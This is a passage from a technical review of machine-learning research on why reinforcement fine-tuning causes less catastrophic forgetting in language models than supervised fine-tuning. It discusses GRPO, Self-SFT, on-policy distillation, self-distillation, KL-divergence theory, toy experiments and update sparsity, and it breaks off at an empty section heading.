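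Written reasoning could also have explained RFT's advantage, since the RFT models in that study reasoned before answering. Lai and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to answer directly, without writing out its reasoning. Apart from the drop in geometry, this model kept most of RFT's advantage. Its average accuracy on the seven tasks was 59.4 percent, close to that of ordinary GRPO, and its MMLU-Pro score was slightly above the original model's.

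### The advantage estimate

Having set aside the penalty and reasoning, Lai and colleagues proposed that RFT forgets less because the spread of the rewards automatically reduces the size of its updates. They define the "forgetting risk" of an update *g* as

$$R(g) = g^{\top} F\, g$$

where *F* is the Fisher information matrix for the earlier tasks. It measures how sensitive the model's answers on those tasks are to changes in the weights, so the risk is high when an update changes weights that matter for them. Under some technical assumptions, they derive

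$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(g_{\text{RFT}})\big] = \mathrm{Var}[r]\cdot R(g_{\text{SFT}}) + \mathcal{E}$$

Var[*r*] is the variance of the reward over the model's answers to a prompt, and 𝓔 is an error term that is small when the model is already fairly accurate. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 0.25, which is its value when the model gets a question right half the time. It falls to 0.09 when the model is right 90 percent of the time. On this account, an average RFT update is at most about a quarter as risky as an SFT update.

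But the risk depends on the square of the update's size, so halving SFT's learning rate could also cut its risk to a quarter. If small updates were the whole explanation, RFT would have no special advantage over gentle SFT. That would fit the reruns by Joshi and colleagues in which gentle SFT forgot roughly as little as GRPO, but not those in which GRPO still forgot less.

The theorem also fits GRPO poorly. It assumes that the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, but GRPO divides that difference by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the variance. As a result, the average square of the advantages is 1 whether one or two of four sampled answers are correct. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it should have forgotten noticeably less than GRPO if variance were the main cause. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the two methods forgot about equally.

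Chen and colleagues tested whether the advantage estimate matters by comparing GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which weights each answer by its raw reward. Their rewards were 1 or 0, so wrong answers carried no weight in REINFORCE, as in the 1–0 runs above. Switching from GRPO to REINFORCE therefore removes negative examples as well as the advantage estimate. The experiment also extends the chemistry result to larger models and other tasks. The table shows the gain on the target task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points.

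| Model | Target task | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

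On MMLU and Countdown, REINFORCE caused no forgetting. This may be partly because it learned less, especially with Llama on Countdown. But Qwen gained slightly more on Countdown with REINFORCE than with SFT, without SFT's large losses elsewhere. Avoiding forgetting on these tasks evidently doesn't require an advantage estimate.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage estimate mainly affects how much the model learns, but their IFEval results support this less well. With Llama, REINFORCE learned almost as much as GRPO but forgot more than twice as much. With Qwen, REINFORCE learned a third as much as GRPO and still forgot more, and SFT had a better ratio of gain to loss than REINFORCE. On instruction following, the advantage estimate or the negative examples that come with it seem to have protected the model from forgetting, and on-policy data was only part of the explanation.

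### Supervised fine-tuning on answers from RFT

If the source of the answers matters most, SFT should cause less forgetting when it trains on answers produced by RFT. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a small image classifier. They tuned one copy with RFT, then used its outputs to train another copy with SFT. The second copy matched the first, within noise, on both the new task and the old one. They concluded that forgetting depends on the model's final behavior, not on the algorithm that produced it.

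Chen and colleagues obtained a similar result with language models, which are very different from a small image classifier. They saved the answers a model wrote during a GRPO run and later used them as SFT examples. The model trained on these examples improved slightly less on the target task than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more. The examples were not strictly on-policy, because another copy of the model had written them, but they were close enough to on-policy to keep most of the benefit.

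Neither experiment removes the need for RFT, because the training answers come from a completed RFT run. But both show that SFT with its usual loss and no grader in the training loop can preserve a model nearly as well as RFT if the examples are suitable.

### How fresh the answers must be

Self-SFT, which trains on the original model's own correct answers, is a simpler way to get suitable examples. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt before training began and compared the result with SFT on a 70B model's answers and with GRPO. These are the average drops on other tasks for the two smaller models:

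| Model | Target task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT preserved IFEval performance fairly well, but in three of the six cases it caused more forgetting than SFT on another model's answers. This is surprising because the original model wrote all the Self-SFT examples itself and should have needed little change to reproduce them.

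Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, similarly found that training Qwen3-32B on its own outputs lowered the model's IFEval score. Training a model on a fair sample of its own answers should, on average, leave it unchanged. But each batch is small and unrepresentative, so it changes the model slightly. The training answers stay fixed while the model changes, so they become more off-policy as training continues. Self-SFT also drifts for a second reason, which is that it keeps only correct answers and so deliberately shifts the model away from its starting point.

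Larger updates should make the drift worse, and Self-SFT did forget less when Chen and colleagues used a lower learning rate. A careful developer would therefore probably see smaller losses than those in the table.

Iterative-SFT replaces the fixed answers with correct answers that the current model generates at the start of each epoch. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as target tasks, and trained until accuracy on the target task matched or exceeded that of SFT. The models forgot little or nothing compared with GRPO.

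This may be the most informative experiment because Iterative-SFT and Self-SFT are so similar. Both train on the model's own correct answers with the ordinary SFT loss, and neither uses negative examples, an advantage estimate or a KL penalty. Iterative-SFT only adds a step that regularly replaces the answers with new ones. It also ran for more epochs, which would normally give a model more opportunity to forget. The study did not include Iterative-SFT runs on Llama or Countdown, so it is unknown whether the method would have prevented the study's worst losses.

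Iterative-SFT is also more practical than full RFT because the model generates answers once per epoch instead of at every step. In principle, a customer could do it through a service that offers only SFT, by sampling answers from the tuned model, discarding the wrong ones and submitting the rest for another round. The customer would need a reliable way to recognize correct answers and a provider that allows repeated tuning of the same model.

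On-policy data helps but is not always necessary. In the reruns by Joshi and colleagues, gentle SFT on another model's fixed answers protected Llama 3.1 8B about as well as GRPO did. On-policy data may help most when the training settings are too aggressive, or when the target task requires larger changes than gentle SFT can make.

### On-policy distillation

RFT needs a grader, and many tasks have no answer that a program can check. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by using another model as a teacher. Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab drew new attention to the method in October 2025 with their post *On-Policy Distillation*. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, relays a chess analogy. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, and SFT is like only watching a grandmaster, whose games contain positions that a novice will never reach. In on-policy distillation,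 the novice plays and an instructor rates every move.

At each step, the model in training (the student) generates an answer to a prompt. The teacher calculates the probability it assigns to each token in that answer, given the tokens before it. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, and the updated student generates the answers for the next step.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the difference in log probability is ln(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, so training makes the token less likely. If the student gives another token 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the difference is +1.10, so training makes that token more likely. These per-token differences can show which step of an answer was wrong, which GRPO cannot do because it assigns one advantage to the whole answer.

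Thinking Machines Lab used the method to repair forgetting. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the company first fine-tuned a model on data from a new domain, which erased some of its earlier behavior. It then distilled from the checkpoint saved before this fine-tuning, which served as the teacher. The student recovered the lost behavior and kept the new knowledge.

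This suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the behavior in a way that was fairly easy to reverse. But the experiment doesn't test whether a model forgets less when it learns a new task through on-policy distillation, because here the teacher taught the old behavior. The repair requires access to the earlier checkpoint and its token probabilities, so a customer of a closed service could do it only if the provider offered it.

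### Self-distillation from examples

For a new task, there may be no better model to act as the teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) solve this by using the student's own model as the teacher and giving it an example answer. Joshi and colleagues compared this method, SDFT, with gentle SFT.

The student generates an answer *y* to a prompt *x* and learns to match the predictions of the teacher, which is also given an example answer *c*. The teacher is prompted to write its own response, which keeps it from copying the example.

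The researchers show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(y,x,c) = \log m(y\mid x,c) - \log m(y\mid x)$$

An answer gets a positive reward if seeing the example in its prompt makes the model more likely to give that answer, so no one has to write a grader. Strictly, the equivalence holds for the KL divergence with the student first. The researchers found that the opposite order worked better in practice, so the version they recommend only approximates the one they analyzed.

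SDFT depends on a good teacher that stays close to the original model. The researchers checked both conditions on tool use with Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct. The model chose the correct tool call 42 percent of the time without an example and every time with one. The researchers read 50 of its answers and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests it wasn't just copying the example. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model tuned with SFT. This comparison doesn't include the student that SDFT produces.

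The test for forgetting trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in sequence. With SFT, performance on each task fell once the model began training on the next. With SDFT, the model learned each task and kept its performance on the others. Since SDFT and SFT use the same examples, the result is good evidence that on-policy training can reduce forgetting without an external reward. An independent comparison by Joshi and colleagues was less favorable to SDFT, since gentle SFT kept up with it on two of three tasks.

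*Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, also finds that self-distillation and SFT learn a single task about equally well. If that is right, a developer who looks only at the target score has little reason to prefer either method.

### On-policy training that still forgets

Self-distillation does not always prevent forgetting. *Denser neq Better* tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a related method in which the model also trains on its own answers (on-policy data). SDPO could speed up learning of the target task, but it did not prevent forgetting, and performance sometimes collapsed on material unlike the training data. The paper concludes that on-policy data alone is not enough for continual learning.

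This conflicts with the simplest reading of the experiments above, in which using the model's own answers is enough. *iSDFT* (2026) suggests a possible reason. SDFT trains the student to fully match the teacher's probabilities at each token, which the paper calls a "maximum-plasticity choice". Even though the student writes the answers, training can still move it far from the original model if the teacher behaves very differently from that model.

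GRPO with a correct-or-incorrect reward constrains the model less than SDPO does. It rewards any correct answer, including the ones the model already tends to give, so the model doesn't need to adopt another style of writing. This difference could explain why models trained with SDPO forget while those trained with GRPO usually don't, but confirming it would take a direct comparison with the same model, prompts and settings.

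## Theory and small models of why on-policy training stays close

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the benefit of on-policy data with two claims. Training a model on its own answers leads it to a solution close to the original model, and a model that stays close forgets less. They proved the first claim for an idealized learner and tested the second mainly on a small image classifier.

### The closest distribution without wrong answers

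Suppose a prompt has a finite set of possible answers, and a trainer samples answers from the original model and discards the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the remaining answers follow the distribution closest to the original model, as measured by KL(new ‖ original), among all distributions that contain only correct answers.

The proof is short. Let *p* be the original model's distribution, *G* the set of correct answers, and *p*(*G*) the probability that the original model answers correctly. Discarding the wrong answers divides the probability of each correct one by *p*(*G*), which gives the distribution *p*(·|*G*). For any distribution *q* that contains only correct answers,

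$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid G)\big) - \ln p(G)$$

The last term is the same for every *q* and measures how far any model must move from the original to always be correct. The term before it measures the extra distance that comes from changing the relative probabilities of correct answers, and it is zero only if *q* equals *p*(·|*G*).

For example, suppose the original model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only B and C are correct. The table compares several ways the model could change to always answer correctly, and gives the divergence for each in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

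| New distribution | A (wrong) | B | C | KL(new‖original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, wrong ones discarded | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| B and C equally often | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

SFT on labels that are always C moves the model 0.69 nats to make it correct and another 0.92 to make it choose C every time, which the task did not require. SFT can also stay close, because labels split evenly between B and C add almost nothing to the 0.69 nats. The movement needed for correctness is unavoidable and grows with the difficulty of the task. A model that is right once in a hundred tries must move at least 4.61 nats to always be right, whatever the training method.

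### From the lemma to policy gradients

The lemma covers one round of sampling and filtering. Shenfeld and colleagues extend it with a theorem about policy gradients, the family of methods that RFT uses. Under assumptions that include a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a convex family of policies, training converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original model, among the policies that the model can represent. The proof treats training as a loop that filters the current model's answers, fits the model to those that remain, and repeats with the new model.

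The detailed proof requires an exponential family, a class of distributions with a simple mathematical form, and the researchers acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet this condition. The proof also assumes that every policy in the family gives every answer some probability, and that the family contains an always-correct policy. Taken literally, these two assumptions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, because an always-correct policy would give that answer zero probability. The result can therefore hold only as a limit that training approaches.

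The proof also needs each fit to be exact, or close enough that the errors add up to a finite total. In practice, RFT takes a small step and then samples again, which can produce a different final model. If the model in the example has one adjustable score per answer, converted to probabilities by a softmax, the exact gradient of the expected reward raises B's score in proportion to 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, and C's in proportion to 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. B gains more because the model already gives it more often. By the time the model is right 95 percent of the time, B makes up about 73 percent of its correct answers instead of 60 percent. If training continued indefinitely, the model would end up always answering B, with a KL divergence from the starting model of 1.20 nats instead of 0.69.

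These figures come from solving the update rule, not from an experiment. They suggest that the theorem describes only a tendency. Small-step RFT drifts toward correct answers that the original model already favored, so it usually stays closer to that model than SFT on arbitrary labels does, but it doesn't generally reach the closest solution.

### The order of the divergence

The theorem is about minimizing KL(new‖original), but Shenfeld and colleagues found KL(original‖new) most predictive of forgetting. In the example, KL(original‖new) is infinite for every always-correct model, because the original model gives answer A half the time and an always-correct model never does.

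Real models rarely become perfect, so comparing them at the same success rate is more useful. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) calls the closest distribution with a given success rate the "matched-success Razor policy". In the example, the policy with 95 percent success gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.57 and 0.38. Another model might reach the same success rate with 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94.

| Model with 95 percent success | KL(new‖original) | KL(original‖new) |
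|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in their original proportions | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Almost always C | 1.31 | 1.86 |

For one prompt and an unrestricted choice of distributions, keeping the original proportions minimizes both divergences, so the mismatch does no harm. It could matter for a real network, which can't represent every distribution and shares its weights across many prompts. For such a network, the theorem does not show that RFT minimizes the divergence used to predict forgetting.

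*Denser ≠ Better* uses the same comparison to explain why SDPO, the self-distillation method described earlier, can still cause forgetting. SDPO's teacher sees extra material, such as a solution. If it strongly favors C, the student ends up farther from the starting model than it needs to be to reach its success rate. The student's own sampling only determines which answers the teacher corrects.

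### ParityMNIST

To test whether distance predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs, which would have taken a lot of compute with language models. They instead trained a small three-layer network on two image tasks. In the first, ParityMNIST, the network sees a handwritten digit and answers with a digit, and any answer that matches the original in being even or odd counts as correct. It can label a picture of a 6 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so the task has many equally good solutions, as most language tasks do. The second task, FashionMNIST, is to recognize items of clothing.

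The researchers first trained the network on 500 images from each task, choosing each digit's label at random from those of the right parity. Then they tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. They compared GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, to SFT on three sets of labels. The first set used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, and the second used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd digits. The third, which they called the oracle, used labels drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to the original network. With 15 learning rates, two schedules and checkpoints saved during training, they had about 500 results for each method.

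The lemma helps explain why these labels differ. If the first stage of training had worked perfectly, the network would give each of the five correct digits a probability of 0.2. Always answering 0 would then have a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the network's distribution, and choosing evenly between 0 and 4 would have a divergence of 0.92. The oracle labels would have a divergence of zero. All three sets of labels are fully correct, so the differences come entirely from favoring some correct digits over others, which the task doesn't require.

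RFT learned the digits with less forgetting than SFT on either arbitrary set of labels. But SFT on the oracle labels preserved clothing recognition better than RFT and had the best trade-off of all. This is good evidence that the SFT loss doesn't itself cause forgetting. The result also fits the observation that small-step RFT doesn't quite reach the closest solution, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

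The appendix defines the oracle as the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(original‖new), but this divergence is infinite for all such distributions if the original network gives wrong digits any probability. This small technical flaw goes away if we take the limit as the success rate approaches 100 percent, which gives the reweighted distribution from the lemma.

### Distance as a predictor

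Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL(original‖new), measured on the digit images, and the results from RFT and SFT fell on a single curve. The results from the two arbitrary sets of labels fell on it too, although they had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. The next table shows how well different measures predicted forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for.

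| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖new) | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between answer distributions | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between answer distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

The two KL divergences predicted forgetting almost equally well, so there is little evidence for preferring one order over the other. Both predicted it much better than the size of the weight change did. This is surprising because the researchers measured the divergences only on the new task, while the forgetting happened on pictures of clothing.

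Individual training steps showed the same connection. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the direction of each update with the direction that would most increase the error on clothing. Updates that caused a larger KL change on the digits tended to point more in that direction. They acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a large change in how the network labels digits should disturb its recognition of clothing.

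### A weaker link in language models

The R² of 0.96 comes from this small network. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues obtained 0.71. They attribute the extra scatter to noisy estimates and note that the errors around the curve average zero. This is weak support for their explanation, because the errors of an ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term always average zero. Lambert quotes the 0.96 in his textbook without mentioning that it comes from an image classifier.

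In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(original‖new) and the average drop on other tasks, which means a linear fit accounts for 27% of the variance in the drop. They estimated each divergence from 100 examples. The table lists each KL divergence with the drop, in percentage points, in parentheses after it.

| Model | Target task | Self-SFT | SFT on a 70B model's answers | GRPO |
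|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 52.4 (6.9) | 61.1 (26.2) | 2.6 (1.6) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 39.3 (34.6) | 48.4 (28.9) | 4.1 (0.3) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 796.7 (25.3) | 1254.7 (24.2) | 70.6 (−0.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 25.0 (3.0) | 47.8 (6.2) | 1.5 (0.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 3.0 (14.0) | 9.2 (11.9) | 0.4 (0.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 896.1 (19.5) | 846.6 (29.5) | 34.9 (0.9) |

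GRPO always had the smallest KL divergence and the smallest drop. But Qwen tuned on Countdown with GRPO had a divergence of 34.9 and lost less than one point, while Qwen tuned on MMLU with Self-SFT had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points. KL values evidently aren't comparable across tasks, perhaps because the divergence adds up over all the tokens of an answer and some tasks have longer answers.

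Pooling the tasks therefore probably makes the link look weaker than it is. When I calculate the correlation separately for each task from the same table, it is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. These figures are rough, because each task has only six models and GRPO is low on both measures every time. Still, they suggest that KL is more useful for comparing runs on one task than for predicting how much training on a new task will reduce a model's other abilities.

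Other experiments in 2026 had mixed results on whether greater divergence goes with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the KL divergence per token, which should reduce the effect of answer length. A larger divergence went with more forgetting of instruction following and math on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction following on another, BioASQ. Each correlation came from only six runs. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models tuned on school math became less helpful and less safe as their divergence from the starting model grew, but larger models lost less.

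*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift, MMD, and predicted that it would explain forgetting. Its SFT run and one of its on-policy distillation runs drifted almost equally far, at 0.01093 and 0.01092, but their retention ratios were 0.83 and 0.95. A short reinforcement learning run drifted just as far and forgot almost nothing. This was a small experiment with another measure, so it doesn't refute the KL result, but it suggests that a single number may not capture everything training changes.

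A theorem in *TMS* (2026) clarifies what distance can guarantee. For any test scored between 0 and 1, with *m* as the tuned model and *m*₀ as the original,

$$\big|\text{change in average score}\big| \le \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(m(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,m_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\Big]$$

The average is over the prompts of that test, not those of the new task. If the divergence on every test prompt is 0.02 nats, the score can change by at most 20 points. At 0.5 nats the limit is 100 points, which allows any change in score. The theorem doesn't cover the link that Shenfeld and colleagues found on new-task prompts. That link is empirical and depends on drift on the new task accompanying drift elsewhere.

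### One mode or two

Chen and colleagues approached the question through the two orders of KL divergence. Lambert gives the derivation. Minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing KL(target‖model), where the target is the distribution of the example answers. RFT with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model‖target) for a different target:

$$m^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,m_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

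Here *r* is the reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, which Chen and colleagues used, this formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e*²⁰, about 485 million. The target is then almost exactly the lemma's distribution, which keeps the original model's correct answers and discards the wrong ones.

The experiments found that RFT forgets less than SFT, the opposite of what the usual intuition about these two orders predicts. On this intuition, SFT should spread out and keep old behavior, because KL(target‖model) heavily penalizes a model that gives too little probability to part of the target. RFT should forget more, because KL(model‖target) allows the model to concentrate on one part of the target and leave out the rest.

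Chen and colleagues simulated this with a model whose "answer" is a single number. The ideal distribution had two bell curves, an old one around −3 with 75 percent of the probability and a new one around 3.5 with the rest. They measured learning by how much the model's distribution overlapped with the new curve, and forgetting by how much it overlapped with the old one.

In the first version, the model was a single bell curve that began near the old one and had to stretch or move to cover the new one. By the time the model's overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, SFT had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve and the RFT counterpart had lost 0.70. SFT forgot slightly less, as the usual intuition predicts.

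In the second version, the model had two bell curves, one near the old target and a spare one around 0.5. SFT reached the same gain but lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old target, because it drew probability away from the old curve to cover the new target. RFT moved the spare curve toward the new target and left the old curve mostly intact. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble this case because they already have many distinct kinds of behavior.

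The learning rate also mattered in the simulation. SFT forgot at a learning rate of 0.15 and failed to learn the new curve at 0.01, and the researchers report no results for rates in between. In the case mentioned earlier where RFT also forgot, the spare curve was farther from the new target. This resembles a hard task in the lemma, where the original model rarely succeeds and must change a lot.

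### A proof, and what it builds in

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved results for the version with two curves. Suppose the model already has both curves exactly right, and training can change only the share of probability β that the old one receives. (This β is not the penalty weight above.) If the curves don't overlap, the SFT loss on new data is

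$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

When the old behavior's share is 0.75, the loss is 1.39. The loss falls steadily as that share shrinks and reaches zero only when the old behavior is gone. The reverse divergence, which represents RFT, is lowest at the desired share, so training retains the old curve. The overlap between the two curves also limits any pull on the old curve's position. This limit shrinks in proportion to exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the centers in standard deviations. The factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

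But in this proof, the target for RFT explicitly includes the old behavior, while SFT trains only on new data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if old examples make up a fraction λ of the SFT data, the best share for the old curve is λ instead of zero. Much of the difference between the methods therefore comes from what each target contains. When real RFT rewards only the new task, its target doesn't explicitly include other skills.

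The simulation and the proof also leave out prompts. A language model has a separate answer distribution for each prompt, so it can learn to answer chemistry questions without taking probability from its answers about cooking. In a real model, interference between the two comes through shared weights, which a mixture of two curves doesn't represent. The mixture is better suited to modeling competing ways of answering the same prompt.

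On-policy sampling can fail in practice even with the favorable target. If only 5 percent of the model's answers are of the old kind, a batch of 32 contains none of them about 19 percent of the time, so the old behavior has no influence on that update. Adding 10 percent old examples, with weights that correct for the addition, reduces that chance to about 0.7 percent. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also analyze TTT-Discover, a recent method close to on-policy training, and find that it can erase the old behavior entirely if its KL penalty is too weak.

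### Learning a teacher's wording

Liang, Jin and colleagues propose a mechanism that does involve prompts and shared weights in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026). "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may strongly prefer one. They ask whether learning such a preference can make a model give wrong answers on an earlier task, even if every training example is correct.

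The model is a single layer that turns a list of numbers representing the prompt into a score for each possible answer. The answers form two classes, such as yes and no, with several wordings in each. All tasks share a rule for which class is correct, but they differ in their typical prompts and in the wordings the teacher uses most often.

For a given model and prompt, SFT and RFT change the balance between the two classes in the same direction. The RFT change is smaller, because it equals the SFT change multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to the correct class. The methods differ in what they do to the wordings. If the model starts with no preference among wordings, RFT with exact gradients never develops one, since every correct wording earns the same reward. The first SFT step shifts the weights for wording *a* by an average of

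$$\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\rho(a)-\frac{1}{M}\Big)\mu$$

plus a part that lies along the direction that determines the correct class. Here η is the step size, ρ(*a*) is how often the teacher uses this wording when its class is correct, *M* is the number of wordings in the class, and μ is the average prompt of the new task. The shift is zero if the teacher uses all the wordings equally.

This shift can cause wrong answers because the model outputs the single highest-scoring wording. Suppose "no" is correct and has a total probability of 0.55, split between two wordings at 0.30 and 0.25, while "yes" has one wording at 0.45. The model answers "yes" even though "no" is more probable overall. Liang and colleagues prove that SFT causes some forgetting if the model starts out perfect on the old task, the average of the new prompts is not zero, and the teacher's preference is stronger in one class than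 in the other. RFT keeps perfect accuracy under the same conditions.

The proof for SFT covers only a limited period of training, and the proof for RFT requires a perfectly accurate grader. The assumption that the model starts with no preference among wordings is also essential. In the three-answer example, where B started out more likely than C, exact RFT gradients widened the gap between them. Real language models start with strong preferences about wording, so RFT will generally strengthen some of them.

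### Why Self-SFT still forgot

The theory does not easily explain why Self-SFT, which trains on the original model's own correct answers, caused heavy forgetting in several of the experiments described earlier. By the lemma, those correct answers come from the distribution closest to the original model's that contains no wrong answers. Self-SFT is in effect the language-model version of training on the oracle labels, which worked better than RFT on ParityMNIST.

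In most cases, Self-SFT evidently didn't reach the nearby solution. For example, Llama 3.2 1B tuned on MMLU ended with a divergence of 39.3 under Self-SFT and 4.1 under GRPO. The lemma describes the distribution that the training answers come from, and a model trained on those answers can end up far from that distribution.

One possible reason is the sampling error mentioned earlier. If the model in the three-answer example sampled five answers per prompt, about 45 percent of the prompts with at least one correct sample would have only B or only C among their correct samples. Training on such a prompt teaches the model to always give that answer. The problem is worse with long answers because nearly every sample is unique. If a model gives each of an answer's 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, learning to reproduce that exact answer every time moves it 10.5 nats from its original distribution,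 compared with 0.69 for discarding the wrong answers in the example.

During a single pass with small steps, these accidents should mostly cancel out across prompts. Over repeated epochs, the model can memorize the particular answers to each prompt. This is conjecture, but it fits the success of Iterative-SFT, which replaced the answers at every epoch. However, the Self-SFT runs lasted only two epochs by default, so the model may not have memorized much.

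The evidence for step size is more direct. As described earlier, Self-SFT forgot less at a lower learning rate. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found a similar effect in distillation, where the learning rate affected forgetting much more than whether the student or another model wrote the answers. With KL(teacher‖student) as the loss, a lower rate removed most of the forgetting at about the same target accuracy. At equal learning rates, students trained on off-policy answers forgot slightly less than those trained on their own answers in nearly every comparison. Large steps may also explain most of Self-SFT's forgetting, but this is still a conjecture because nobody has varied the step size, the number of samples and the number of epochs separately in those runs.

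None of these reasons easily explains the result for Qwen 2.5 1.5B tuned on MMLU. Self-SFT kept it closer to the original model than SFT on the 70B model's answers did (a divergence of 3.0 compared with 9.2), yet its performance on other tasks fell slightly more. The lemma and the theorem apply only to answers on the training prompts, so Qwen may have drifted more on the other tasks than on MMLU. Researchers could check this by measuring the divergence on those tasks' prompts.

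## Measurements of how much the weights change

KL divergence measures how much a model's answers have changed. Training changes those answers by changing the model's weights, so if RFT changed far fewer weights than SFT, that might explain why it preserves more of the original model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported this difference, but later work traced much of it to the way computers round numbers.

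### Sparse updates in published models

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the update sparsity of open models, which is the share of weights that have the same value before and after a stage of training. After reinforcement learning, it ranged from 68.5 to 96.0 percent across ten models and seven algorithms, which the researchers summarize as changing only 5 to 30 percent of the weights. Their appendix includes several more models, one with an update sparsity of only 53.2 percent. After SFT, only 6 to 15 percent of the weights were unchanged.

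Four of the seven algorithms (DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO) learn from fixed answers labeled as better or worse, so they don't count as RFT here. The other three are GRPO, PPO and PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps. Sparsity with these three ranged from 68.5 percent in a 7B math model to 86.0 percent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained for more than 8,000 steps. RFT therefore changed between 14 and 31.5 percent of the weights, and even 14 percent of a 7B model is almost a billion weights.

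The SFT stages in this comparison usually came first, started from base models and used different data, so it was not a matched experiment. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison of two 14B models that Huan and colleagues had trained from the same base on math problems. Sparsity was 18.8 percent after SFT and 68.3 percent after GRPO. The gap is still large, though the two runs may also have differed in learning rate and number of updates.

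Mukherjee and colleagues varied one factor at a time to find the cause of the sparsity. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, had little effect. Sparsity was 69.8 percent with the KL penalty and 68.8 percent without it. The source of the answers seemed to matter much more. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent unchanged. The researchers concluded that sparsity comes mainly from training on answers the model already tends to give, which fits the on-policy experiments described earlier.

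### What counts as unchanged

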